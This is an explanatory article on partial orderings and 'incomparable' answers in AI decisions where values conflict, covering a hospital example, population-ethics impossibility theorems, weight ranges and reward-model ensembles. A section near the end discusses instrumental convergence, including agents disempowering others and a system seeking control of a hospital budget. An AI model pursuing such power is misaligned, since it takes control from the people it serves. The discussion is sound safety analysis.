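# Partial orderings and the "incomparable" answer in automated decisions with conflicting values

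## What a partial ordering is and what the answer "incomparable" adds

A partial ordering is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs of options unranked. Most automated decision systems use a stricter ranking that gives each option a single score, so for any two options, either one is better or they tie. A partial ordering also allows two options to be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Economists and philosophers have long used this mathematical concept to describe choices in which several values conflict. Its application to AI is more recent and mostly concerns systems that make decisions in which serious human interests conflict, such as length of life and fairness.

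For example, a hospital might have one treatment slot and four candidates for it. A doctor gives each candidate two scores from 0 to 10, one for how much the treatment would help and one for how urgent the need is. Candidate A gets 8 for benefit and 4 for urgency, B gets 5 and 8, C gets 9 and 1, and D gets 4 and 3. A higher score always means a stronger claim to the slot, and nothing else about the candidates matters.

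### Ranking on one scale

The usual engineering solution is to multiply benefit by one weight and urgency by another, add the results, and treat the candidate with the highest total. This is called scalarisation, and the weights act as an exchange rate between the two values. With equal weights, one point of urgency makes up for one point of benefit, but with weights of 0.9 on benefit and 0.1 on urgency, it takes nine.

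| Candidate | Benefit | Urgency | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | **6.8** | 7.6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | **6.5** | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.6 | **8.2** |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Each column of totals ranks all four candidates, but each puts a different one first, so whoever picks the weights in effect picks the patient. Someone who sees only B's total of 6.5 can't tell that another weighting, perhaps just as defensible, would have put someone else first.

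Planning software in self-driving cars typically chooses a trajectory by minimising a single cost function, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency (Wang, 2025, *AI Agents and Hard Choices*). Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. Wang calls this practice pragmatic rather than normative, because no one claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

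Language models also end up with a single scale, but in a different way. In a common training method, people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will favour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that people have to pick one of the two answers and cannot report that they find them incomparable.

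Such a scale is called a utility function. It assigns numbers to options so that a better option always gets a higher number and equally good options get the same one. Not every ranking has a utility function. The notation X ≽ Y means "X is at least as good as Y". A ranking of a finite set of options has a utility function if and only if it meets two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states roughly as follows.

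- **Completeness:** for any options X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- **Transitivity:** for any options X, Y and Z, if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

It is easy to see why. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so any ranking that numbers can represent must have both properties. In the other direction, a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options puts them in a row, possibly with ties, and numbering the row from the bottom gives a utility function. A ranking with both properties is a total ordering. (Mathematicians often reserve "total order" for rankings without ties and call the kind that permits ties a total preorder or a weak order.)

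### The fourth answer

A partial ordering keeps transitivity and gives up completeness. What this allows becomes clear from two yes-or-no questions about a pair of options.

| Is X at least as good as Y? | Is Y at least as good as X? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | X is better |
| No | Yes | X is worse |
| Yes | Yes | Equally good |
| No | No | Incomparable |

Completeness rules out only the bottom row, where neither option is at least as good as the other. A single score also rules it out, however careful the choice of weights, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. So a system that works from one score per option cannot return "incomparable" for any pair. Better data would not remove this restriction, because it comes from the form of the output.

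Two lists of scores can be incomparable, unlike two single numbers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) build a learning method on this fact in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. An expert compares two courses of behaviour and gives one of the four answers, and the method tries to recover a separate score for each objective. In their example of autonomous driving, where speed conflicts with safety, an expert's refusal to rank two trajectories helps to locate the conflict between the objectives.

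Whether it is reasonable to require a complete ranking depends partly on the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the requirement is fairly compelling when all the options are investment portfolios, but much less so when the choice is between two more people becoming literate and two more people living to sixty. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard utility theory that does not assume completeness. Drago and colleagues note that von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves disputed the assumption's validity.

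It also depends on what a ranking represents. Some economists identify a person's preferences with the choices they make or are disposed to make. On that reading, preferences are automatically complete, provided that the person always has to choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more desirable, which helps to explain the choice. Someone can then choose A over B without judging that A is better. The hospital will treat someone, and an observer could record "A over B" from that alone, but the doctor may have made no such judgement. The case for a fourth answer needs this second reading, because "incomparable" would have nothing to describe if a ranking only recorded what a system did.

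### Comparing the candidates without weights

One option Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This comparison needs no exchange rate between the values. A dominates D, scoring 8 to 4 on benefit and 4 to 3 on urgency. B also dominates D, scoring 5 to 4 on benefit and 8 to 3 on urgency. In each of the four remaining pairs, one candidate has the higher benefit and the other the higher urgency.

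| Pair | Higher benefit | Higher urgency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | Incomparable |
| A and C | C | A | Incomparable |
| A and D | A | A | A is better |
| B and C | C | B | Incomparable |
| B and D | B | B | B is better |
| C and D | C | D | Incomparable |

If dominance is the only ground for calling one candidate better, the result is a partial ordering with two ranked pairs and four incomparable ones. Unlike equality, incomparability is not transitive, so the incomparable pairs in the table cannot all be ties. A is incomparable with C, and C is incomparable with D. If "incomparable" meant "equally good", A would be exactly as good as D, but A is better than D on both counts.

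Dominance also requires less information than a weighted sum, because it uses only which score is higher and not the size of the gap. Suppose the doctor had used a different scale for urgency, on which B got 5 instead of 8 and the others kept their scores. The four candidates would still be in the same order of urgency, so every row of the table would stay the same. But with equal weights, B's total would drop from 6.5 to 5.0, and the slot would go to A.

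### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Benefit and urgency may well have no common unit of measurement, which would make them incommensurable. Options that differ in incommensurable values can still be comparable. A is plainly better than D, for example, even if no rate exists for converting benefit into urgency.

One option can also be plainly better than another without dominating it. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang gives the example of justice and mercy. Even if no unit measures both, a state policy of proportional punishment is a better way of achieving political legitimacy for the state than a meter maid's merciful decision not to write someone a parking ticket, because the policy is a major instance of justice and the decision is a trivial instance of mercy. The comparison has to specify a respect in which one option is better,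 which here is the legitimacy of the state. Options without a common unit of value can therefore still be comparable, but options that cannot be compared at all have no common unit, since a common unit would be one way of comparing them.

Writers in this area use the key terms inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some authors, including the philosopher Joseph Raz, use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. Wang applies "incommensurable" to pairs of options where neither is better and the two are not equal, and insists that the relation holds between options, not objectives. Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly, because she allows that some of these pairs stand in a further positive relation, parity. The important distinction is between values that lack a common unit and options that are not equally good even though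 neither is better.

Pareto dominance alone leaves far too much unranked. Wang imagines a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, because each offers something the other lacks, but nobody finds the choice hard. The hospital example is less extreme. C would gain more than twice as much from treatment as D (9 against 4) and is only two points less urgent, so a doctor could reasonably judge C the better candidate without a general exchange rate between benefit and urgency. The four incomparable pairs in the table are therefore an upper limit. Almost anyone who accepts the scores will accept the comparisons that dominance provides, and further judgements can add more, for instance through a range of acceptable weights.

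### A best option and a maximal option

A total ordering of finitely many options always has a best option, one that is at least as good as every other, although several may tie. A partial ordering of finitely many options guarantees only at least one maximal option, one that no other available option beats. A best option is always maximal, but a maximal option may not be at least as good as every other.

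Of the four candidates, A, B and C are maximal, but none of them is best. D is not maximal, because A and B are both better than it. C is maximal only because no other candidate matches its benefit score of 9, and it does not dominate any candidate, not even D. A candidate can therefore be maximal without being better than any other. If the doctor added the judgement that C is better than D, the maximal candidates would still be A, B and C.

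So the weighted sum selects one option whatever the weights, while the partial ordering leaves three. The partial ordering still rules out D, without anyone having to assign a weight to urgency.

The hospital could fill in the missing comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring incomplete preferences to be extendible. This means it should be possible to complete them without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. The hospital's partial ordering meets this requirement, since eight of the 24 ways to rank four candidates without ties keep both A and B above D. A comes first in three of the eight, B in three, C in two and D in none. But the dominance comparisons give no reason to prefer any one of these eight rankings.

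People disagree about whether a maximal option is good enough to justify choosing it. The economist Amartya Sen (1997) explains in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that the question is hard to avoid because people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. Sen calls choosing an option that is not worse than any other "maximization", and choosing one that is at least as good as all the rest "optimization". Engineers tend to use the two words as synonyms, which works when there is a single score because the maximal options and the best options are the same in a total ordering.

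Peter Eckersley proposed giving AI systems this fourth answer in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019, first posted at the end of 2018). The paper argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not rank every outcome. Eckersley concedes that the largest difficulty is knowing how an agent should then act. The hospital, for example, has three maximal candidates for one slot and still has to choose which of them to treat.

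## Why some argue that high-stakes systems should not rank every outcome

Eckersley's argument starts from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how good their lives are. Philosophers in this field have proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that no consistent ranking of populations can meet all of a small set of conditions that seem hard to deny. A system that ranks every outcome therefore violates at least one of the conditions in some cases. Eckersley thinks that the designers of high-stakes systems have no right to choose which one.

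### Four conditions that form a cycle

Eckersley uses two theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The longer one shows that any total ordering of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One of these is that adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. The shorter theorem has four conditions, and Thomas proves it in three lines in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*.

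Suppose 0 stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, 3 for a life barely worth living, and 100 for an excellent life. The proof compares four populations.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P1 | 1 million people at 100 |
| P2 | 1 million people at 101 and 1 billion people at 1 |
| P3 | 1.001 billion people at 2 |
| P4 | 1.001 billion people at 3 |

Each condition ranks one pair. As before, ≽ means "at least as good as", and ≻ means "better than".

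- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living gives a population at least as good as the original. So P2 ≽ P1.
- **Inequality Aversion:** for any well-off group, there is some larger number of badly-off people such that putting everyone on one level, even a level just above the worst, is at least as good. Suppose that a billion is enough here. So P3 ≽ P2.
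- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than anyone in the other, it is better. So P4 ≻ P3.
- **Quality:** at least one population of people with equally excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. Let P1 be that population. So P1 ≽ P4.

Given transitivity, Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance together imply that P4 is better than P1. This contradicts Quality, which implies that P1 is at least as good as P4. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the view that, for any population like P1, some large enough population like P4 is better. Most philosophers who write about this conclusion want to avoid it.

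Inequality Aversion requires less than its name suggests, so it is less open to challenge than it may seem. Arrhenius points out in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that even a theory that strongly favours the well-off can satisfy it. Such a theory might require a hundred people to rise from 0 to 10 in welfare to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10.

### Four replies that Eckersley rejects

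Eckersley argues that the tensions in a puzzle about a billion extra people already arise in bureaucracies and decision-support tools, and that people can make a long series of small decisions that turn out badly overall. On this view, designers should not put off such puzzles just because today's systems make only small changes to the world. The worry is greatest for tools that users rarely question.

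Learning values from people doesn't avoid the problem if the result is a utility function, which ranks every outcome. A supervisor might pick P2 over P1, P3 over P2, P4 over P3 and then P1 over P4. Each answer is reasonable, but no utility function fits all four, so the training has to override at least one, and nobody has decided which.

Another reply is to look for good weights to balance the conflicting values. In the longer theorem, those values are total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering. A designer might give the total and the average fixed weights that look sensible for the present world population. If new technology later allows far more people to exist, the total can grow so large that the average no longer makes any difference. Eckersley argues that more elaborate schemes, such as an imaginary parliament in which ethical theories vote, have a similar problem.

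Finally, one can give up a condition. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for example, defends the Repugnant Conclusion and so gives up Quality. This reply is logically sound, but Eckersley argues on political grounds that building one answer into a system would at present be irresponsible, because people are deeply uncertain and divided about which condition to give up.

### Why at least two links must become incomparable

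Eckersley would rather let the system answer that some of these populations are incomparable. Doing this for only one pair is not enough. If the system calls P1 and P4 incomparable but keeps the other three links, then P4 ≻ P3 ≽ P2 ≽ P1, and transitivity makes P4 better than P1, so the pair is comparable.

If the system gives up only one link in the cycle, whichever link it chooses, the remaining links still connect the same two options, and transitivity ranks them. For example, if P2 and P3 are the only incomparable pair, then P2 ≽ P1 ≽ P4 ≻ P3, which makes P2 better than P3. At least two links therefore have to become incomparable. Two are enough for these four populations, because if P1 is incomparable with each of the others, the remaining chain P4 ≻ P3 ≽ P2 is consistent.

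### Dropping completeness is not enough

With their conditions as they stand, the theorems also apply to partial orderings, although Eckersley presents them as results about total orderings. Thomas's proof relies on transitivity, not completeness. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius, 2022) likewise starts from a definition of a population ranking that allows incompleteness.

A partial ordering removes the contradiction only if at least two of the four conditions also become weaker. Quality and Inequality Aversion require one population to be at least as good as another, and two incomparable populations fail that requirement. They meet the weaker requirement that one be *not worse* than the other, which Eckersley calls "uncertain satisfaction" of a condition.

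Weakening one condition is not enough to remove the conflict, as Dominance Addition shows. Eckersley already uses its weak form, which requires only that the addition not make the population worse. Thomas shows that the conflict remains. Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance still make P4 better than P2. If P1 is at least as good as P4, then P1 is better than P2, which even the weak form rules out.

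The weak versions of the conditions are very easy to meet. A ranking that applied Egalitarian Dominance and called every other pair of populations incomparable would satisfy that condition in full and the other three in their weak form, but it would be almost useless. Consistency alone is therefore a poor reason to adopt a partial ordering. Defenders of one also need to explain why particular pairs are incomparable.

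Eckersley points to one such explanation, from the philosopher John Broome's book *Weighing Lives* (2004). On this view, adding a person makes the world better if their welfare is above some neutral level and worse if it is below, but the neutral level is vague. In a simple example, a population's total is each person's welfare minus the neutral level, added up across the population. The example assumes that every neutral level from 0 to 10 is acceptable, and that one population counts as better than another only if its total is higher at all of them.

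| Population | Value in millions, neutral level 0 | Value in millions, neutral level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 90 |
| P2 | 1,101 | −8,909 |
| P3 | 2,002 | −8,008 |
| P4 | 3,003 | −7,007 |

P2, P3 and P4 are the same size, so the choice of neutral level cannot change their order. P1 ranks last at one end of the range of neutral levels and first at the other, which makes it incomparable with all three. Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance hold in full, while Dominance Addition and Quality hold only in the weak form. Two is the minimum number of conditions that must be weakened. This result depends on the range. If the lowest acceptable neutral level were 3, P1 would rank above P2 at every level in the range, and Dominance Addition would fail outright.

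On this explanation, populations are incomparable because they differ in size. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, argues that a difference in size alone does not make populations incomparable, even within a limited range. Parfit eventually proposed a different source, a conflict between the quality of the best lives and the total amount of welfare. In his version of the cycle, Inequality Aversion is the principle that fails. Arrhenius objects that this conflict is hard to find in the individual steps. In one step, the best-off fall only from 101 to 99 while everyone else rises from 95 to 99. Even if a small loss to one person and a similar gain to another were incomparable, the change should be an improvement once enough people gain.

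The same problem arises if we ask which population it would be wrong to choose, instead of which is better. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* restates the conditions in that form, with a slightly different condition about equality. If all four populations are available, choosing P3 is wrong, because P4 has the same number of people and all of them are better off. If choosing P3 is wrong, so is choosing P2, which has as many people as P3 but less welfare and more inequality. If choosing P2 is wrong, so is choosing P1, and if choosing P1 is wrong, so is choosing P4. Every choice is then wrong, but an acceptable morality should always leave at least one permissible choice.

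This argument uses neither completeness nor the transitivity of "better than". Someone who accepts a vague neutral level can still block it if any maximal option is permissible. P2 is wrong because P4 is better, but no available population is better than P1, so P1 stays permissible. Here too, accepting a partial ordering avoids the contradiction but means giving up part of a condition, in this case the choice version of Dominance Addition.

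### A probability for each total ordering

Eckersley proposes a second model, which keeps total orderings but spreads probability over them. The system might assign a 70% probability to one outcome being better and 30% to the other, instead of calling them incomparable. This approach suits someone who thinks that a correct total ordering exists but is unknown. It also suits machine learning, because a model trained on human judgements can output such probabilities directly.

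The cycle limits how confident the system can be. Suppose that *n* conditions form a cycle, and let *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ be the probabilities that the correct ordering violates each of them. Every total ordering violates at least one condition, since none can satisfy the whole cycle. The expected number of violations is therefore at least one:

*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ ≥ 1

Some condition has a probability of at least 1/*n* of being violated, because if every probability were below 1/*n*, their sum would be below 1. Eckersley reaches the same bound with a longer argument that uses inequalities between the pairwise probabilities.

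No better bound is possible. Repeatedly moving the first population in the order P1, P2, P3, P4 to the end gives four total orderings, each of which breaks a different condition.

| Ordering, worst to best | Condition violated |
|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, P4 | Quality |
| P2, P3, P4, P1 | Dominance Addition |
| P3, P4, P1, P2 | Inequality Aversion |
| P4, P1, P2, P3 | Egalitarian Dominance |

If each ordering has probability 1/4, so does each violation. For a cycle of length *n*, the same construction gives each violation a probability of exactly 1/*n*. This is the lowest the largest probability can be, but it is not a recommendation, since hardly anyone would put a 25% chance on Egalitarian Dominance being false. If a system assigns Egalitarian Dominance probability 1, at least one of the other three conditions must have a probability of violation of 1/3 or more.

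Probabilities are easier to act on than a bare answer of "incomparable". The system could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. But it has to consider all the options together. In the equal mix, P2 has a 75% probability of being better than P1, and the same is true of P3 over P2, P4 over P3, and P1 over P4. A system that compared two populations at a time and always moved to the one more likely to be better would go round in a circle.

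Longer cycles make this worse, because 1/*n* shrinks and each step looks almost certain. A related proposal by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz has the same difficulty. They measure how incomparable two options are by the share of permissible orderings that rank them differently, and they call an option "almost better" if nearly all of these orderings rank it higher. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, reply that if all permissible orderings but one rank an option higher, one plausibly ought to choose it. A long sequence of such choices could then still lead from excellent lives to lives barely worth living. They also argue that to block a stronger version of the sequence, Hájek and Rabinowicz must allow that one population is not worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off.

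### Does the cycle affect ordinary decisions?

Eckersley applies these results to autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice, the allocation of medical resources and AI that acts without its designers' input. The theorems do not apply equally well to all of these. The four-condition cycle requires populations of different sizes, and one of its steps adds a billion people. The hospital choosing among four existing patients makes no such comparison. Eight total orderings agree with every dominance comparison between those patients, so the hospital can rank all four without contradiction.

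Eckersley conjectures that researchers would find similar theorems for freedom, knowledge, fairness and other goods if they studied those goods for as long as they have studied welfare, and cites early impossibility results about fairness in prediction. Those results show that a single prediction tool cannot meet certain criteria all at once, so some compromise is necessary. They do not show that no total ordering of the possible compromises is acceptable. The welfare theorems therefore apply most directly to decisions that affect how many people will exist. Even there, their practical effect is open to dispute. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, offer two "deflationary" responses to the worry that unresolved population ethics leaves people seriously ignorant about which climate policies to pursue.

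More recent arguments start from ordinary moral disagreement. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) model each social group as sorting a language model's possible actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and conclude that one model cannot satisfy every group. This follows only if, in some situation, no action is acceptable to all the groups. The paper's formal assumption is only that two groups disagree about some action, which is too weak, since both might accept a different one. But situations with no action acceptable to every group surely exist, and they don't involve imaginary populations. Habib and colleagues recommend collecting richer judgements, including partial orderings, so that disagreement is recorded rather than averaged out.

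*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) relies instead on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for these values. The argument applies to hospitals and courts as much as to future populations. However, incommensurable values do not by themselves make any particular pair of options incomparable.

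### The case for a total ordering

Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can rank populations by total welfare, which puts P4 first and P1 last. This ranking violates Quality but satisfies Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance in full. A partial ordering that violates none of the four outright can satisfy at most two in full. Anyone who wants to satisfy more of the conditions in full therefore has a reason to prefer the total ordering, provided they can accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

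Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, answers defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion with a theorem that does not assume the conclusion is false. The theorem replaces Quality with a weaker condition that is harder to give up. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and repaired it, with a slightly weaker result. A defender of total welfare also has to accept that, against some background populations, adding people with terrible lives together with enough people whose lives are barely worth living is better than adding any given number of people with excellent lives.

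Some philosophers have also adopted incomparability for a reason that may be mistaken. Parfit argued that if enough extra people can always outweigh a slight loss of welfare, a series of such steps leads to lives barely worth living, and he appealed to imprecise comparisons to block this conclusion. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, shows that the series need not get that far, because the losses can keep shrinking so that welfare approaches a limit well above that level. A complete and precise ranking can therefore avoid the conclusion. This removes one argument for incomparability but does not affect the four-condition cycle, which takes only four steps and includes an unequal population, whereas Broome considers only equal ones.

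The strongest practical reason for a total ordering is that people can inspect it. If a hospital publishes its weights, patients can object to them, auditors can check whether the system follows them, and the hospital can change them. With a partial ordering, the system still has to pick one of the maximal options, and Spizzirri argues that it must then use an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or pass every such decision to a person. An implicit weighting still involves a trade-off, but one that is harder to find than a published one.

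This is a serious objection to a partial ordering with an undocumented tie-break. It has less force if the system reports the incomparable options and the rule that chose between them, since the rule can then be inspected too. Published weights are also incomplete, since they do not show which other acceptable weightings would have reversed the result. Bykvist (2024), in *Escaping the Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, explores treating the satisfaction of a condition as a matter of degree, which could help either side. A total ordering that broke one condition slightly might then be preferable to a partial ordering that left a great deal unranked. Eckersley similarly suggests, as further work, weighting the conditions and measuring how badly an action violates each.

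### Two conjectures about certainty and power

Eckersley's last, separate reason to avoid total orderings concerns instrumental convergence, which worries many AI safety researchers. This is the idea that powerful agents with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and preventing interference. Eckersley suspects that certainty about goals is a large part of the problem and offers two conjectures.

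- **Totalitarian convergence:** powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives, for which more is always better, will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
- **Pluralistic non-convergence:** powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so, unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

Eckersley argues informally for both conjectures but proves neither. The argument is that an agent unsure of what is right has more reason to tolerate others who act differently, and that totalitarian politics has often rested on claims of moral certainty.

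Pluralistic non-convergence looks doubtful, because instrumental convergence is a claim about what many objectives have in common. Suppose a system is unsure how to weigh benefit against urgency, but controlling the hospital's budget would help it with both. Every acceptable ranking then puts having control above not having it, so a partial ordering does too, just as a total ordering would. The uncertainty restrains the system only if some of the acceptable rankings give weight to other people's freedom to decide. In that case, the restraint comes from valuing that freedom, and a total ordering could give weight to it too.

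Later work addresses related questions. Habib and colleagues discuss disagreement between groups rather than the pursuit of power. Spizzirri considers any specification of values dangerous once it stops responding to new circumstances. On that view, a partial ordering that nobody can revise would also be dangerous.

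## How to build a partial ordering from several values

A system that can answer "incomparable" needs a rule for deciding which pairs of options get that answer. The four main rules differ in the information they need, the pairs they leave unranked and the ways they go wrong. The hospital's four candidates can serve as a test case for each. A scores 8 for benefit and 4 for urgency, B scores 5 and 8, C scores 9 and 1, and D scores 4 and 3.

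### Pareto dominance

Pareto dominance, which uses only the order of the candidates on each value, ranks two of the six pairs of candidates. With more values, it would usually rank fewer pairs.

Suppose that options X and Y get random scores on *k* independent values, with no ties. On each value, X has an even chance of scoring higher, so the chance that X scores higher on all of them is (1/2)ᵏ. The same goes for Y. In every other case, neither dominates:

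P(neither dominates) = 1 − 2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ

| Number of values | Chance that neither option dominates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) derives the same probability and points out that it depends on the values being independent. Dominance is more common if options that do well on one value tend to do well on the others, and rarer if the values conflict.

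A system that compares many options on few values can rule out most of them, because an option stays maximal only if no other option dominates it. For a fixed number of values *k* and a large number of random options *n*, the average number of maximal options is close to (ln *n*)ᵏ⁻¹/(*k* − 1)! (Ilienko and Jin, 2026, *Pareto points in growing dimensions*). With two values and 1,000 options, the average is about seven.

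With enough values, almost no option is dominated. There are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs among *n* options, and the first option in a pair dominates the second with probability (1/2)ᵏ. The expected number of pairs where this happens falls below one when 2ᵏ exceeds roughly *n*², which takes about 2.885 ln *n* values. Ilienko and Jin prove that, as *n* grows, the number of dominated options grows without limit if *k* stays far enough below this threshold and tends to zero if *k* stays far enough above it. The threshold is about 13 values for 100 options and 20 for 1,000. Allmendinger and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated problems with 1,024 options each. Fewer than 5% of the options were maximal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

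A system that scores its options on 20 values will therefore answer "incomparable" almost every time if it relies on dominance alone. That answer would depend more on the number of values than on how hard the choice is. Dominance is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the hospital adds waiting time as a third value, and D has waited one day longer than A and B. Neither A nor B dominates D any more, even though A's expected benefit is twice D's. Anyone who wants to keep an option from being ruled out only has to find a value on which it scores slightly better.

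Wang notes that Pareto methods in machine learning usually serve as an early step that removes dominated options. Comparing the remaining options then requires another method.

### Agreement across a range of weights

A designer who can't defend one exact exchange rate between values may still be able to rule out extreme ones. The weight range is the set of weightings that remain. One option is at least as good as another if its weighted total is at least as high at every weighting in the range, and better if its total is also higher at some weighting.

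Suppose the hospital accepts any weight on benefit from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remainder on urgency. One point of benefit is then worth between two-thirds and one and a half points of urgency.

| Candidate | Total with weight 0.4 on benefit | Total with weight 0.6 on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| B | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| C | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| D | 3.4 | 3.6 |

We only need to check the two ends of the range, because the gap between two candidates' totals changes linearly with the weight. A candidate who is ahead at both ends is therefore ahead everywhere in between. A and B both beat C, and all three beat D. A has three more points of benefit than B, and B has four more points of urgency than A. With weight *w* on benefit, A is ahead of B only if 3*w* > 4(1 − *w*), or *w* > 4/7 (about 0.57). Since 4/7 lies inside the range, A and B are incomparable. Using the range, we can rank five of the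 six pairs, compared with two using dominance, and C is no longer maximal.

The result depends on where the range ends.

| Weight on benefit | Resulting ordering |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A and B above D; all other pairs incomparable |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | A and B above C, and C above D; A and B incomparable |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | B, then A, then C, then D |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | A above B and C, and both of them above D; B and C incomparable |

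The widest possible range gives the same ordering as dominance, and a range that contains a single weight gives an ordinary weighted sum. If the hospital lowers the top of its range from 0.6 to 0.55, B becomes the best candidate and gets the slot. Choosing the width of the range is therefore a value judgement. The economists Karni and Vierø have developed measures of how incomplete a preference is, which could help designers compare ranges, but no such measure can determine which weights are acceptable.

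It helps to publish the weight at which each pair changes order. This is 0.57 for A and B, 0.64 for B and C, 0.75 for A and C, and 0.29 for C and D. A doctor who objects to 0.6 as the top of the range can then see that raising it to 0.62 would change nothing, while lowering it to 0.55 would decide the case.

A weight range allows for disagreement about the weights but takes the scores as given, so the scales still need to be meaningful. A weighted sum counts a step from 2 to 3 on a scale the same as a step from 7 to 8. On the alternative urgency scale described earlier, which gives B 5 instead of 8, A would beat B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and B and C would become incomparable.

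Engineers often handle several objectives by running a weighted sum repeatedly with different weights, but they also can't find every maximal option by keeping the winner of each run. Suppose a fifth candidate, E, scores 6 for benefit and 5 for urgency. No other candidate dominates E, but B has a higher total whenever the weight on benefit is below 0.75, and A has a higher total whenever it is above 1/3. Every weight falls in at least one of these ranges, so E never comes first. Allmendinger and colleagues recommend non-linear formulas for problems with options like E.

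### A set of utility functions

The weight range is a special case of a more general construction. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, define a *multi-representation* of an ordering as a set *U* of functions such that:

X ≽ Y if and only if *u*(X) ≥ *u*(Y) for every *u* in *U*

In the hospital example, each *u* is the weighted total at one weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Any such set of functions gives a transitive ordering, because if every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z. Two options are incomparable if one function ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher. They are equally good only if every function ranks them equally. For a weight range, this happens only if the two candidates have identical scores on both values.

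Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, start instead from an ordering of lotteries, which are options that give each outcome some probability. They don't assume that the ordering is complete, but they do assume that it is transitive and meets two standard conditions of utility theory. *Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, preserves their order. *Continuity* requires, roughly, that a ranking that holds throughout a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. They prove that some set of utility functions then represents the ordering in the way just described, for any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones.

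This result gives designers a reason to take unanimity seriously. If someone accepts all of standard utility theory except completeness, their preferences match the rankings on which every utility function in some set agrees. The theorem does not show that these functions are weighted sums of benefit and urgency, so the hospital has to defend that assumption separately.

Aumann took a different approach in 1962, looking for a single function that gives the better option a higher number whenever the ordering ranks a pair. (In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. It holds when finitely many linear functions define the ordering, as the totals at 0.4 and 0.6 do in the hospital example.) The total with equal weights is such a function for the range from 0.4 to 0.6, because it agrees with all five ranked pairs. But it also puts B above A, without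 showing that the ordering left that pair unranked. Dubra and colleagues make this objection to Aumann's approach. Maximising the single function finds a maximal option but doesn't identify the others.

### An ensemble of reward models

Wang suggests building an AI agent that checks for unanimity among several reward models, each giving slightly different weights to the same objectives. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, it treats them as equal. If they score different options highest, it treats the choice as hard. Engineers often combine models by vote, but Wang argues that a vote here would discard the disagreement the agent needs to identify hard choices.

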